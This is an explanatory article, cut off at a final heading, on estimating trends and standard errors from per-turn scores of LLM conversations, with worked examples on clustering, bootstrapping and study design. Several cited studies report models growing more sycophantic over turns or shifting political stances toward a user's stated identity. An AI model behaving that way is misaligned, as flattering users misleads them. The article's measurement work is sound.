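# Inferring trends from per-turn conversation scores when turns are not independent

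## Per-turn scores and the assumption of independent turns

A per-turn score is a number or label for one turn of a conversation, usually one reply from a large language model to its user. The score can come from a person, a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories), or a second language model acting as a judge. Researchers collect these scores to find out whether a model's behaviour changes as a conversation goes on. It might grow more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to flatter users or give way to their opinions, or drift away from the character its developers gave it. Researchers usually report the result as a trend, such as the model agreeing with people more the longer they talk with it. To find the trend, they normally score every turn in a set of conversations and fit a line to the scores.

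The benchmarks listed in *Beyond Single-Turn* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of multi-turn evaluation, range from 80 dialogues of two turns each (MT-Bench) to 2,337 dialogues averaging 43 turns (WebLINX). Only one benchmark in the survey's table, ABC-Eval, uses human scorers. The rest use a language model as judge or an automatic measure such as a pass rate. Model judges are cheaper than human scorers, and the case for using them rests partly on the MT-Bench work, where strong judge models agreed with human evaluators more than 80% of the time.

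*Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) describes 300 conversations in which a model's stated position comes under pressure for five turns. To score turn N, a judge reads the transcript up to turn N and classifies only the model's reply at that turn. In the 289 conversations with a valid verdict at every turn, the model held the same position throughout in 31.5%, and in 26.6% it began neutral or refused to answer and ended up agreeing with the claim.

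Another way to state a trend is to count the failures at each turn. In *FIGS* (2026), a sycophancy benchmark with five user turns per conversation, 6% of the failures cited by the judge are in the model's first reply and 57–63% are in the last two, where an even spread would put 40%. Not every type of failure is concentrated in late turns. In a second category, which the benchmark labels calibrated validation, 56% of the failures at severity level 3 are in the first reply, though there are only 72 such failures.

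### From scores to a slope

Agreement scores rose over the course of debates between language models in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026). Pairs of models debated 20 controversial topics for 20 turns each, and in the main conditions one model argued in support and the other against. A judge model, GPT-OSS-20B, graded each turn for agreement with the previous turn, on five levels from −1 (direct rejection) to 1 (explicit endorsement). Average agreement rose from 0.279 in turns 0–2 to 0.688 in turns 18–20, while the share of argument that consisted of rebuttal fell from 0.157 to 0.061.

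That comparison uses only an early window and a late one. The more common summary is a slope, the average change in score per turn. An analyst finds it by regression, plotting every score against its turn number and fitting the straight line that minimizes the sum of the squared vertical distances between the scores and the line. If the rise that Ko and Geiping report were a straight line, its slope would be about 0.023 per turn (0.409 spread over the 18 turns between the middles of the two windows). Slopes per turn look tiny, so people often convert them to the change over many turns. *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), a study of drift in model personas, fits a line to the judge's scores against turn number and multiplies the slope by 99 to get the change from turn 1 to turn 100.

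In the simplest version, pooled regression, the analyst puts every turn of every conversation into one table, one row per turn, and fits a single line as though the rows were independent observations. Schessl (2026), in the preprint *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot*, describes the usual tests as treating turns "as rows in a flat table", and found no correction for the dependence between turns in 26 of about 30 recent papers. The fitted line often describes the data well, but the reported uncertainty is unreliable.

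### What goes into the standard error

An estimated slope depends partly on which conversations happened to be sampled. Its standard error is the typical amount by which it would vary if someone repeated the whole study many times. The p-value and confidence interval both depend on the standard error. The p-value is the probability of getting a slope at least this far from zero, in either direction, if the true slope were zero and the standard error were right. People tend to forget the second condition. A 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above it, as Miller (2024) recommends for benchmark scores in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. Over many repetitions, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true slope, again provided that the standard error is right.

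For a pooled regression the standard formula is

$$\mathrm{SE}(\hat b)=\frac{s}{\sqrt{\sum_i (t_i-\bar t)^2}}$$

where $\hat b$ is the estimated slope, $s$ is the typical distance of a score from the line, $t_i$ is the turn number in row $i$, and $\bar t$ is the average turn number. The sum runs over all rows, so a table with more rows gives a smaller standard error.

Independence enters when one derives this formula. Two scores are independent, in the sense that matters here, if knowing that one lies above the line gives no hint about whether the other does. The estimated slope is a weighted sum of all the scores, and the variance of a sum has two parts. Write $d_i$ for $t_i-\bar t$ and $e_i$ for the distance of score $i$ from the true line, with variance $\sigma^2$. Then

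$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat b)=\frac{1}{\left(\sum_i d_i^2\right)^2}\left[\;\sigma^2\sum_i d_i^2\;+\;\sum_{i\neq j} d_i d_j\,\mathrm{Cov}(e_i,e_j)\right]$$

The first part comes from the variance of each score, and the second from the covariance of each pair of scores, which measures how they vary together. If all scores are independent, every covariance is zero, and only the first part remains. It equals the square of the simple formula, with $s$ as the estimate of $\sigma$. If the scores are not independent, the simple formula omits the second part.

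Duplicating every row in the table shows the problem in an extreme form. The slope stays the same, but the standard error falls by a factor of about 1.4 and the p-value drops, even though the copies add no information. The same thing happens to a lesser degree when rows partly repeat one another.

Miller looked at real benchmarks whose questions come in groups, such as DROP, a reading-comprehension test with several questions about each passage. On DROP, the usual formula gave a standard error of 0.44 for a model's average score, while a formula that allows for the grouping gave 1.34, about three times as much. For RACE-H, another reading test with grouped questions, the ratio was only 1.10, so the size of the error depends on more than whether questions are grouped. These ratios apply to averages and do not carry over to slopes. In the expression above, the weights $d_i$ are negative for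 early turns and positive for late ones, which makes the effect on a slope harder to predict.

### Why turns of one conversation depend on one another

A language model computes each reply from all the text before it, including its own earlier replies. The user writes the next message in response to that reply, and the message becomes part of the text the model uses for its next reply. Schessl treats dependence between turns as a consequence of this process, whatever the language or platform, except for measures designed to carry no memory from one turn to the next. That seems right about the mechanism, but the strength of the dependence has to be measured for each score.

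In one of Ko and Geiping's transcripts, a debate about school uniforms, Gemini Flash Lite opened with mild praise for GPT-4o mini, which returned the praise, and the exchange turned into mutual congratulation with hardly any argument left. Once that has happened, the agreement score at turn 15 is almost entirely predictable from the score at turn 14. Across Ko and Geiping's debates, the overlap in wording between consecutive turns, where 1 would mean identical text, rises to roughly 0.67–0.85 for the GPT, Gemini and Nemotron models but only to about 0.2 for Grok and Claude.

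Scoring can also add dependence between turns. When a judge grades each turn's agreement with the previous one, the text of turn 7 affects both its own score and the score of turn 8. A judge that rereads the transcript at every turn sees the same opening messages each time, so those messages can influence every score in the conversation.

It helps to separate three forms of dependence, because they affect a slope differently:

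- Conversations differ in level: scores run high from start to finish in one and low in another.
- Conversations differ in trend: scores climb in one and stay flat or fall in another.
- Neighbouring turns resemble each other: when a score lies above its own conversation's line, the next one probably does too.

The first two are easy to see in Ko and Geiping's figures for single models. Nemotron's agreement is high throughout and changes little, starting at 0.796 and ending at 0.904. Qwen 3.5's rises from 0.146 to 0.842. Grok 4.1's also rises a lot, from −0.123 to 0.358, but ends well below where Nemotron's started. These are averages over many debates, and individual conversations presumably vary more.

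### What a study samples, and what the claim is about

A standard error describes how much an estimate would vary if someone repeated the study, so its meaning depends on what counts as a repetition. Miller treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from a much larger unseen pool, a super-population, and the error bar as the uncertainty about the average over that whole pool. For a trend over turns, the natural pool consists of conversations. A researcher who wants more data starts a new conversation, with another user or topic, and each turn then follows from the earlier ones rather than being drawn at random. Repeating a study of 40 conversations therefore means collecting 40 new conversations, and extending the old ones from 20 turns to 200 would not be a substitute, even though it would add more rows.

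This is why the conversation is normally the unit of analysis, meaning the thing counted to measure how much evidence there is. The population is then roughly "conversations between this version of the model and users of this kind, on topics of this kind". Published claims are often vaguer, and a failure percentage can leave unclear what was counted. In parts of the *FIGS* breakdown, a transcript with several rule tags counts once per tag, so a single bad conversation can appear several times.

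Sometimes the right unit of analysis is larger than a conversation. For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 8,473 conversations from 530 people, each of whom talked with four models on four occasions. Each person's sixteen or so conversations share that person's habits and opinions, so 530 is the safer sample size for a claim about people in general. Schessl's corpus has 202 conversations but only five users. Simulated users are a different population from human users. Kirk and colleagues found that their simulated participants were far more alike than the real ones, and that the simulated conversations developed over the turns in ways that human conversations did not. A slope estimated precisely from simulated conversations can therefore still be a poor guide to human ones.

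Ko and Geiping use the same 20 topics for every pair of models, and they compute intervals for several of their other measures by resampling topics. They give no standard error for the rise in agreement. They present it as background to their main findings, which is reasonable, but a reader who wants to cite 0.279 and 0.688 as a general trend cannot tell how much those numbers would change with other topics or a different set of models.

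### Forty conversations of twenty turns

In an invented example, a team simulates 40 conversations of 20 turns between one model and a range of users, and a judge scores each of the 800 replies for sycophancy from 0 to 10. The team fits a pooled regression and gets a slope of 0.025 points per turn, or just under half a point from turn 1 to turn 20.

The scores scatter around the line by about 1.6 points. The average turn number within a conversation is 10.5, and the squared distances from it add up to 665, or 26,600 over 40 conversations. Dividing 1.6 by the square root of 26,600, about 163, gives a standard error of 0.010. The slope is therefore 2.5 standard errors from zero, with a p-value of about 0.012 and a 95% confidence interval from about 0.005 to 0.045. This is significant at the customary threshold of 0.05, so the team could report that the model grows more sycophantic as conversations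 go on.

The 800 rows form 319,600 pairs, and the standard error of 0.010 is right only if the covariances of those pairs sum to zero. Zero covariance is a reasonable guess for two replies from different conversations. But in 7,600 of the pairs, both replies come from the same conversation, and the pooled output doesn't show how their scores covary.

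## How dependence changes the standard error of a slope

The effect of the 7,600 same-conversation pairs on a standard error depends on what the analyst is estimating. For an average score, they nearly always make the true standard error larger than the simple formula gives, often several times larger. For a slope in turn number, they can make it larger or smaller. A cluster is a group of observations that may depend on one another, here the turns of one conversation. Much of the standard advice about clustered data was developed for averages and for predictors that behave like averages, so it helps to look at averages before slopes.

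### The design effect for an average score

Suppose the team with 40 conversations of 20 turns wanted only the average sycophancy score, and that the conversations' average levels have a standard deviation of 1.0 point. Scores within a conversation vary around its level with a standard deviation of 1.2, so the two variances are 1.00 and 1.44. The intraclass correlation is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between conversations, 1.00/2.44 or about 0.41. It is also the correlation between two scores picked at random from the same conversation.

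Lai and Kwok (2014), in *Examining the Rule of Thumb of Not Using Multilevel Modeling*, quote the survey statistician Leslie Kish's definition of the design effect from 1965: the actual variance of an estimate divided by the variance it would have in a simple random sample with the same number of elements. For an average over clusters of $m$ observations, with intraclass correlation $\rho$, it is

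$$\mathrm{deff}=1+(m-1)\,\rho$$

With 20 turns and $\rho=0.41$, this comes to 8.8. The simple formula gives the team's average a standard error of 0.055 points, but the true one is 0.164, about three times as large. The effective sample size, the number of independent scores that would estimate the average equally precisely, is 800/8.8, or 91. Longer conversations hardly raise it, because it approaches $k/\rho$ as $m$ grows, where $k$ is the number of conversations. With 40 conversations, it can never exceed about 98.

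Numbers of this size are not unusual. In a school example from Lai and Kwok, 20 pupils per class and an intraclass correlation of 0.36 give a design effect of 7.84. On MGSM, a mathematics benchmark that repeats each question in ten languages, Miller found a standard error 1.88 times the naive one. Squaring that ratio gives a design effect of about 3.5, which implies an intraclass correlation of roughly 0.28 between translations of the same question.

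### Moulton's factor, and why turn number is an odd predictor

In a regression the inflation depends on the predictor as well as on the scores. The standard approximation, known as the Moulton factor after the economist Brent Moulton, appears in Cameron and Miller (2015), in *A Practitioner’s Guide to Cluster-Robust Inference*, as

$$\tau\simeq 1+\rho_x\,\rho_u\,(m-1)$$

where $\tau$ is the number by which to multiply the simple formula's variance, $\rho_u$ is the correlation of the errors within a cluster, and $\rho_x$ is the correlation of the predictor within a cluster. If the predictor takes a single value throughout each cluster, $\rho_x$ is 1 and the factor reduces to the design effect for an average.

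*An Illustration of a Pitfall in Estimating the Effects of Aggregate Variables* (Moulton, 1990) gives an example of this. As Cameron and Miller describe it, the data covered the earnings of 18,946 people in 49 state groups, with predictors measured for whole states. The errors of two people from the same state had a correlation of only 0.032, but with about 387 people per state, this increased the variance about 13-fold and made the correct standard errors 3.7 times the default ones. The same problem would arise in conversation research if 20 of the 40 conversations ran with one system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and 20 with another. A comparison of the two groups' average scores would then have the full design effect of 8.8.

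Turn number behaves quite differently. Every conversation runs through the same values from 1 to 20, so conversations do not differ at all in their average turn number. Within a conversation, the deviations from that average sum to zero, which makes the predictor slightly *negatively* correlated: if one turn is late, the other 19 are on average a little early. The exact value is $\rho_x=-1/(m-1)$, or −0.053 for 20 turns. Putting it into Moulton's formula gives

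$$\tau=1-\rho_u$$

With $\rho_u=0.41$, the true variance of the slope is 0.59 times the pooled regression's estimate, so the slope's estimated standard error is too large. The same correlation made the average's standard error too small by a factor of three.

Cameron and Miller note that the variance rises when the predictor and the errors have within-cluster correlations of the same sign. They call this "the usual situation", but it does not hold here. Scott and Holt (1982) had earlier found that clustering tends to affect regression estimates less than it affects averages, provided that clusters are about equal in size. They also warned that the usual confidence intervals and tests can still be seriously misleading.

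The formula assumes, though, that any two turns of a conversation are equally correlated, as they are when conversations differ only in the overall level of their scores. If their trends differ too, it is easier to derive the standard error from the slopes of individual conversations.

### The variance of an average slope

Write the score at turn $t$ of conversation $c$ as

$$y_{ct}=(\alpha+u_c)+(\beta+v_c)\,d_t+r_{ct}$$

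where $d_t$ is the turn number minus its average, as before. The population has an average level $\alpha$ and an average slope $\beta$, and each conversation departs from them by its own $u_c$ and $v_c$. What is left over at each turn is the residual $r_{ct}$. The variances of the three random parts are $\sigma_u^2$, $\sigma_v^2$ and $\sigma_r^2$, and for now the residuals are independent of one another.

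Fit a separate line to one conversation. Its slope is the sum of $d_t\,y_{ct}$ divided by $S$, where $S$ is the sum of the squared $d_t$. Substituting the model gives

$$\hat b_c=\beta+v_c+\frac{1}{S}\sum_t d_t\,r_{ct}$$

The level $u_c$ drops out because it multiplies the sum of the $d_t$, which is zero. Raising every score in a conversation by two points raises its fitted line without changing the slope. The remaining variation comes from the conversation's real departure from the average slope, with variance $\sigma_v^2$, and from the noise in fitting a line to $m$ scattered points, with variance $\sigma_r^2/S$.

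When all conversations have the same length, the slope of the pooled regression is exactly the average of the $k$ separate slopes. Conversations are independent of one another, so the variance of that average is the variance of one slope divided by $k$:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat b)=\frac{1}{k}\left(\sigma_v^2+\frac{\sigma_r^2}{S}\right),\qquad S=\frac{m(m^2-1)}{12}$$

For 20 turns, $S$ is $20\times 399/12=665$. $S$ grows roughly with the cube of the number of turns, so doubling a conversation's length cuts the variance from fitting noise in its slope by a factor of about eight. The slope variance $\sigma_v^2$ does not shrink with length.

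The term in brackets is familiar from research on how people change over time. In *Precision, Reliability, and Effect Size of Slope Variance in Latent Growth Curve*, Brandmaier, von Oertzen and colleagues (2018) divide the real slope variance by this same sum, real variance plus $\sigma_r^2/S$, to get growth rate reliability. This is the share of the variation among fitted slopes that reflects real differences between people. The researchers want to detect those differences, but someone estimating an average trend has to treat them as a source of uncertainty.

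The pooled regression uses the same scores in another way. Its standard error starts from the scatter of all 800 scores around one line, which mixes together the level differences, the residuals and the fanning-out of conversations with different slopes:

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{pooled}}^2\approx\frac{1}{kS}\left(\sigma_u^2+\sigma_r^2+\sigma_v^2\,\frac{S}{m}\right)$$

The pooled variance differs from the true variance in two ways. It includes $\sigma_u^2$, which does not affect the slope estimate when conversations are equally long, and it gives the slope variance only $1/m$ of its correct weight. The first error makes the standard error too large and the second makes it too small, so the pooled result can be too cautious or too confident, depending on which error is larger.

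### If conversations differ only in level

If the 40 conversations have a level standard deviation of 1.0, a residual standard deviation of 1.2, and the same true slope, their scores scatter around the pooled line with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2.44}$, or 1.56 points. Dividing by 163, as before, gives a pooled standard error of 0.0096. The true standard error is 1.2 divided by 163, or 0.0074.

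The team's slope of 0.025 is then 3.4 standard errors from zero, compared with 2.6 in the pooled output. If there were no trend, the pooled test at the nominal 5% threshold would give a false positive only about 1% of the time, but it also misses more real trends than a test that accounts for the dependence. So the common warning that clustering always inflates significance is false for a slope in turn number.

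Lai and Kwok tested a similar case by simulation. They generated data in which clusters differed only in their average outcome, ignored the clusters in the analysis, and compared the reported standard errors with the actual spread of the estimates over 2,000 simulated datasets per condition. For a predictor that varied within clusters, the standard error of the slope was never more than 5.7% too small. Their predictor had no within-cluster correlation, so Moulton's factor equals 1 and clustering makes no difference. Turn numbers have a slightly negative within-cluster correlation, because every conversation repeats the same sequence.

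All of this holds only if conversations are equally long. If some run to 40 turns and others stop after five, the average turn number differs between conversations, and their differences in level can again affect the estimated slope.

### If the trends themselves differ

If the true slopes also vary, following a normal distribution with an average of 0.025 points per turn and a standard deviation of 0.08, about 38% of conversations really do become less sycophantic over time. Between turn 1 and turn 20, a slope one standard deviation above the average adds only 1.5 points more than the average slope, on a scale from 0 to 10. Larger differences in trend occur at least between models, as with Nemotron and Qwen 3.5 in Ko and Geiping's debates.

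The scatter around the pooled line grows only slightly, from 1.56 to 1.63 points, and the pooled standard error becomes 0.0100. The true standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.0064+1.44/665}{40}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.0064+0.0022}{40}}\approx 0.0146$$

The slope was 2.5 standard errors from zero in the pooled output, but the correct figure is 1.7. The p-value rises from 0.012 to about 0.095, using the t distribution with 39 degrees of freedom because there are only 40 slopes to average. The same distribution gives a 95% interval from about −0.005 to 0.055. If the population had no average trend, the pooled test would still find a significant one about 18% of the time.

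The team could not have detected the problem from the scatter, because 1.56 and 1.63 both round to the 1.6 points in its original output. The pooled analysis gives the same standard error in both cases, to within rounding, but it is too large in one case and too small in the other. To tell the cases apart, the team has to look at how scores covary within conversations.

The variance expression in the previous section shows why differences in trend between conversations affect the slope's standard error much more than differences in level. A difference in level adds the same covariance to every pair of turns in a conversation. The weights $d_i d_j$ are positive for pairs on the same side of the midpoint and negative for pairs on opposite sides, and over all pairs of different turns the negative weights slightly outweigh the positive. A difference in trend adds a covariance of $\sigma_v^2\,d_i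 d_j$, which always has the same sign as the weight. Turns on the same side of the midpoint deviate in the same direction and turns on opposite sides deviate in opposite directions, so every such pair raises the variance of the slope. In their lecture slides *Spatially Correlated Data*, Cameron and Miller (2025) state the general principle that what matters is the within-cluster correlation of the product of the predictor and the error.

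Lai and Kwok used simulations to test a rule of thumb from education research that an analyst may ignore clustering if the design effect is below 2. When slopes varied between clusters and the design effect was 1.9, the reported standard error was also too small, by 17–29%. It was still substantially too small with 50 observations per cluster. In the 40 conversations, the reported standard error is 32% too small.

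I would not use the rule for trends at all, because a design effect computed from the intraclass correlation measures the wrong thing.

In the example where only levels differ, the design effect is 8.8 and the pooled test of the slope is too cautious. When there are no level differences and the slope standard deviation is 0.08, the intraclass correlation is zero and the design effect is 1, yet the pooled test gives false positives about 29% of the time.

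Setting the two variances against each other gives a better check. The pooled standard error of a slope is too small whenever

$$\sigma_v^2\,S\left(1-\frac{1}{m}\right)>\sigma_u^2$$

In the example the left side is about 4.0 and the right side is 1.0. Because $S$ grows quickly with length, which side is larger can change with the number of turns, even for the same population of conversations. With these variances, the pooled test rejects the null hypothesis too rarely up to 12 turns and too often from 13 onwards. Checking the method on short conversations would therefore not reveal the problem on long ones.

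### If neighbouring turns resemble each other

Serial correlation, the correlation between scores at nearby turns of one conversation, inflates the significance of a slope even when every conversation has the same true trend. Suppose the residuals have a lag-1 correlation (between neighbouring turns) of 0.5, and that the correlation halves with each further turn, to 0.25 at a distance of two, 0.125 at three, and so on. The fitting noise in each slope then grows by the factor

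$$1+2\sum_{h=1}^{m-1}0.5^{\,h}\,\frac{\sum_t d_t\,d_{t+h}}{S}$$

where $h$ is the distance between two turns. The fraction at the end measures how far turns at that distance share the same side of the midpoint. For 20 turns it is 0.85 at a distance of one, 0.70 at two and 0.56 at three, and it turns negative at eight, by which point the correlation has almost disappeared. The sum works out to a factor of 2.4. In very long conversations the fraction stays close to 1 at every distance that matters, and the factor approaches $(1+0.5)/(1-0.5)=3$.

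With a variance 2.4 times as large, the true standard error rises from 0.0074 to 0.0114. If conversations also differ in level by a standard deviation of 1.0, the pooled formula still gives about 0.0096, so the false-positive rate is about 10%. Without the level differences, the rate would be about 21%. The two errors in the pooled formula happen to partly cancel here, which is not a reason to trust it.

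When conversations have equal length, errors that are equally correlated throughout a conversation make the true standard error of the slope on turn number smaller than the pooled one, while errors whose correlation fades with time can make it larger. Cameron and Miller note the opposite order for economic panels, where the same states or people appear year after year and fading correlation does less harm than equal correlation. They have in mind predictors that are strongly and positively correlated within a state, such as a policy that stays in force once the state adopts it.

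Differing trends and serial correlation can occur together. With a slope standard deviation of 0.08 and a lag-1 correlation of 0.5, the standard error is 0.0170. The slope of 0.025 is then only 1.5 standard errors from zero, and the pooled test has a false-positive rate of about 25%. Serial correlation is hard to estimate from real scores when conversations are short.

### More turns or more conversations

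Suppose the team doubles its 800 scored replies, either with 40 conversations of 40 turns or with 80 conversations of 20 turns. If trends differ between conversations and residuals are independent, the longer conversations reduce the standard error from 0.0146 to 0.0129, and the additional conversations reduce it to 0.0103. If the estimate stayed at 0.025, it would pass the usual threshold for significance only with 80 conversations.

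Adding turns to each conversation helps less and less because it reduces only the fitting noise. At 20 turns, that noise is a quarter of the variance of a fitted slope (0.0022 out of 0.0086), and at 40 turns it is 4%. The rest is real variation between conversations, which only more conversations can average out. Miller describes the same limit when an evaluator asks a model each benchmark question several times. In his worked example, two answers per question cut the variance of the average score by a third and six cut it by five ninths, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds, because the remaining third comes from which questions happened to be in the benchmark.

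To plan a study, the team can turn the variance formula round. A test at the 5% level has 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a trend that really exists, when the true slope is about 2.8 standard errors from zero. The number of conversations required is therefore

$$k=\frac{7.85\left(\sigma_v^2+\sigma_r^2/S\right)}{\beta^2}$$

where 7.85 is the square of 2.8 before rounding. For a true slope of 0.025 and the variances of the example:

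| Turns per conversation | True standard error with 40 conversations | False positives of the pooled test with 40 conversations | Conversations needed for 80% power | Total turns needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0244 | 3% | 300 | 3,000 |
| 20 | 0.0146 | 18% | 108 | 2,160 |
| 40 | 0.0129 | 55% | 84 | 3,360 |
| 80 | 0.0127 | 77% | 81 | 6,480 |

The team needs at least about 81 conversations, however long they are, since $7.85\times 0.0064/0.025^2$ is 80.4. Its actual study, with 40 conversations of 20 turns, had only about a 40% chance of detecting a slope of this size. The design that needs the fewest turns in total has about 18 turns per conversation, and designs with 15 to 20 need nearly as few.

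The false positives column shows that adding turns makes the pooled analysis less reliable, even though it appears more precise. Longer conversations make the true standard error slightly smaller but the pooled one much smaller. At 40 turns, a team using the pooled test would find a significant trend more than half the time in a population with no average trend, because the slopes of the 40 conversations it sampled would not average exactly zero.

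The spacing of the scored turns matters too, since $S$ depends on how far they lie from the middle. In research on human development, *Optimal planned missing data design for linear latent growth curve models* notes that seven measurements over 12 years may have the same power as four over 14. Similarly, a team that pays for each judgement could score only the first five and last five turns of each 20-turn conversation, which would halve the number of judgements and keep 88% of $S$. The standard error in the example would rise only from 0.0146 to 0.0149. But with no scores from the middle of the conversation, the team could not tell a steady rise from a sudden jump at turn 10.

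These sample sizes depend heavily on the slope variance, which a team rarely knows before collecting data. With 20 turns per conversation, the team would need 48 conversations if the slope standard deviation were 0.04 instead of 0.08, and 209 if it were 0.12. A pilot with a few dozen conversations estimates the slope variance only roughly, but even a rough estimate is more useful than knowing exactly how many turns there will be. Comparing trends between two models takes even more data. With 20 conversations for each model, the difference between their slopes would have a standard error of 0.029, twice that of the single slope estimated from all 40.

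## Clustering and bootstrapping by conversation

The example in the previous section assumed the variances used to compute its standard errors. With real scores, the team does not know the slope variance or the lag-1 correlation, and 20 turns per conversation are few for estimating either. It can instead estimate the standard errors from how much whole conversations differ from one another. This works for any kind of dependence between turns within a conversation, provided that the conversations are independent.

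### One number per conversation

The simplest method is to fit a separate line to each of the 40 conversations and keep only the slopes. The slopes are independent observations, so an ordinary one-sample t test applies. The standard error of their average is their standard deviation divided by the square root of 40.

Suppose the team's slopes average 0.025 with a standard deviation of 0.0925, which is what the example's variances imply when trends differ and residuals are independent. Then t is 1.71 and the p-value is about 0.095, the same as with the variance formula. But the team didn't need the formula's inputs, because the spread of the fitted slopes already reflects them, along with any serial correlation. The slopes are also worth plotting. About 24 of the 40 would be positive here, which gives a better idea of the trend than the p-value does.

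An even simpler summary is the last score minus the first. It needs no fitted line, but it ignores the 18 turns in between. In the example, the average difference would be 0.475 points with a standard error of 0.36, so t drops from 1.71 with slopes to 1.32. To match the precision of the slopes, the team would need about 1.7 times as many conversations. Most of the lost precision comes from using a single noisy score at each end. If the team subtracts the average of the first five turns from the average of the last five, t is 1.67, almost as high as with slopes.

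Harshavardhan (2026), in *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models*, used the difference between turn 5 and turn 1 to test whether a model's stated confidence changes when it builds on its own earlier answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 each answered a question and then four neutral follow-ups, such as a request for more detail. In a control condition, the models answered the same question five times in separate conversations. The question set had 150 items, but the multi-turn condition used only 15 per model to save costs.

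Harshavardhan preregistered the main hypothesis that confidence would rise, but the results did not support it. Claude's confidence fell by 3.2 percentage points on average (t = −2.43 with 14 degrees of freedom, p = 0.029). GPT-5.2's rose by 0.7 points (p = 0.181) and Gemini's by 0.1 (p = 0.164). For Gemini, the abstract gives a t of 0.38, while the results section and appendix give 1.47. The appendix also lists 0.379 as Gemini's effect size, so the abstract probably reports the effect size as t by mistake. Gemini's result is not significant with either value.

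These tests count conversations rather than turns, so they avoid the error of the pooled regression, but the sample is small. Claude's confidence fell by 9.4 points on the five open-ended questions, by 0.2 on the five technical ones and not at all on the five factual ones, where it was already close to 100%. Nearly all of the reported drop therefore comes from five conversations. The p-value of 0.029 is the smallest of three, one per model, and would miss the Bonferroni threshold of 0.017 for three tests. The confidence prompt also appears only once per conversation, so it is unclear how the study obtained values for both turn 1 and turn 5.

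The same study includes an analysis of variance that is easy to misread as evidence of a trend. It tests whether the averages at the five turns differ in any way. Claude's calibration error, the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, was 0.352, 0.115, 0.344, 0.076 and 0.320 at turns 1 to 5. The result is highly significant (p < 0.001), and Harshavardhan calls this drift. But the values swing up and down, and the last is slightly lower than the first.

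### The cluster-robust standard error

A team may want to keep the pooled regression, for instance because it includes other predictors such as the topic. It can then leave the fitted line alone and replace only the standard error. For a slope in turn number, the cluster-robust variance is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}(\hat b)=\frac{\sum_{c}\left(\sum_{t} d_{ct}\,\hat e_{ct}\right)^2}{\left(\sum_{c}\sum_{t} d_{ct}^2\right)^2}$$

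where $\hat e_{ct}$ is the distance of the score at turn $t$ of conversation $c$ from the pooled line, and $d_{ct}$ is the turn number minus its overall average. The denominator is the same as in the exact variance of a slope in the first section.

The numerator adds up the weighted residuals within each conversation before squaring the total. Squaring a sum produces the product of every pair of its terms, so the estimate includes the observed covariance of each of the 7,600 same-conversation pairs. It leaves out pairs from different conversations, which amounts to assuming that their covariance is zero.

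If a conversation's scores rise faster than the pooled line, its squared total is large, because its early scores lie below the line and its late ones above it, so most of the products are positive. If conversations are equally long, differences in their level cancel out, as before.

With equal lengths, the total for each conversation is exactly $S(\hat b_c-\hat b)$, where $S$ is again 665, $\hat b_c$ is the conversation's own slope and $\hat b$ is the pooled one. The whole expression then simplifies to

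$$\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}(\hat b)=\frac{1}{k^2}\sum_c(\hat b_c-\hat b)^2$$

This is the variance from the t test on slopes, but with a divisor of $k^2$ instead of $k(k-1)$. The team gets a standard error of 0.0144 instead of 0.0146. Most software multiplies this variance by a factor close to $k/(k-1)$, which removes the difference.

Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, reports results both with and without clustering by conversation. In 7,500 conversations with six assistants, a scripted user revealed a political identity, asked a question such as whether abortion should be legal, and pressed twice for a direct answer. Two model judges scored the three answers. The main regressions estimate how far an answer moves towards the user for each step on the scale of identities. Their standard errors are heteroskedasticity-robust, which means they allow the scatter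 to differ from row to row but still treat the three answers as independent. An appendix repeats the regressions with clustering:

| Outcome and assistant | Change per step of user identity | Standard error, answers independent | Standard error, clustered by conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stance on abortion, GPT | 0.79 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Stance on abortion, DeepSeek | 1.53 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Stance on climate change, Grok | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
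| Stance on gun control, Grok | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Refusal on abortion, Claude | 0.060 | 0.009 | 0.015 |

The user's identity stays the same throughout a conversation, so Moulton's factor applies in its ordinary form. With three answers per conversation, the standard error can grow by at most a factor of the square root of three, about 1.7. The standard error for Claude's refusals grew by close to that limit, which suggests that Claude mostly refused at all three turns or at none. None of the effects on stance lost significance at the 5% level, although the p-value for Grok and gun control rose from 0.001 to 0.022.

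One result became more significant. DeepSeek's refusals on Catalan independence varied slightly with the user's identity, and the p-value for that variation fell from 0.069 to 0.006. Timoneda explains that refusal varied more within conversations than between them. When an assistant refuses at one turn and answers at the next, the two deviations partly cancel when summed, so the squared total is small. The appendix does not give clustered standard errors for the coefficient that most resembles a trend, the change in stance from one pressure message to the next.

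### The conversation bootstrap

A bootstrap imitates repeating the study by drawing new samples from the data already collected. For the 40 conversations it works like this:

1. Draw 40 conversations at random from the 40, with replacement. Some come up twice or more, and on average about 36% do not come up at all.
2. Take all 20 turns of each drawn conversation in their original order. If a conversation came up twice, include it twice, as two separate conversations.
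3. Fit the pooled regression to these 800 rows and record the slope.
4. Repeat the first three steps 10,000 times.
5. Use the standard deviation of the 10,000 slopes as the standard error, and their 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the ends of a 95% interval.

In the example, this gives a standard error of about 0.0144 and an interval from about −0.003 to 0.053, slightly narrower than the t test's interval of −0.005 to 0.055.

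Bootstrapping single turns instead of whole conversations makes the standard error too small. If the team draws 800 rows from the 800, every conversation contributes roughly 20 rows to every resample. The mix of climbing and falling conversations therefore hardly changes between resamples, although it would change if someone repeated the study with new conversations. The slopes vary only as much as they would with 800 independent scores, and the standard error is about 0.0103, almost the same as in the pooled regression.

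The main advantage of the bootstrap over the formula is that it works for nearly any statistic. In step 3, the team could replace the slope with the turn at which average sycophancy first exceeds 5, or with the share of conversations that end with a higher score than they started with.

### Choosing the cluster

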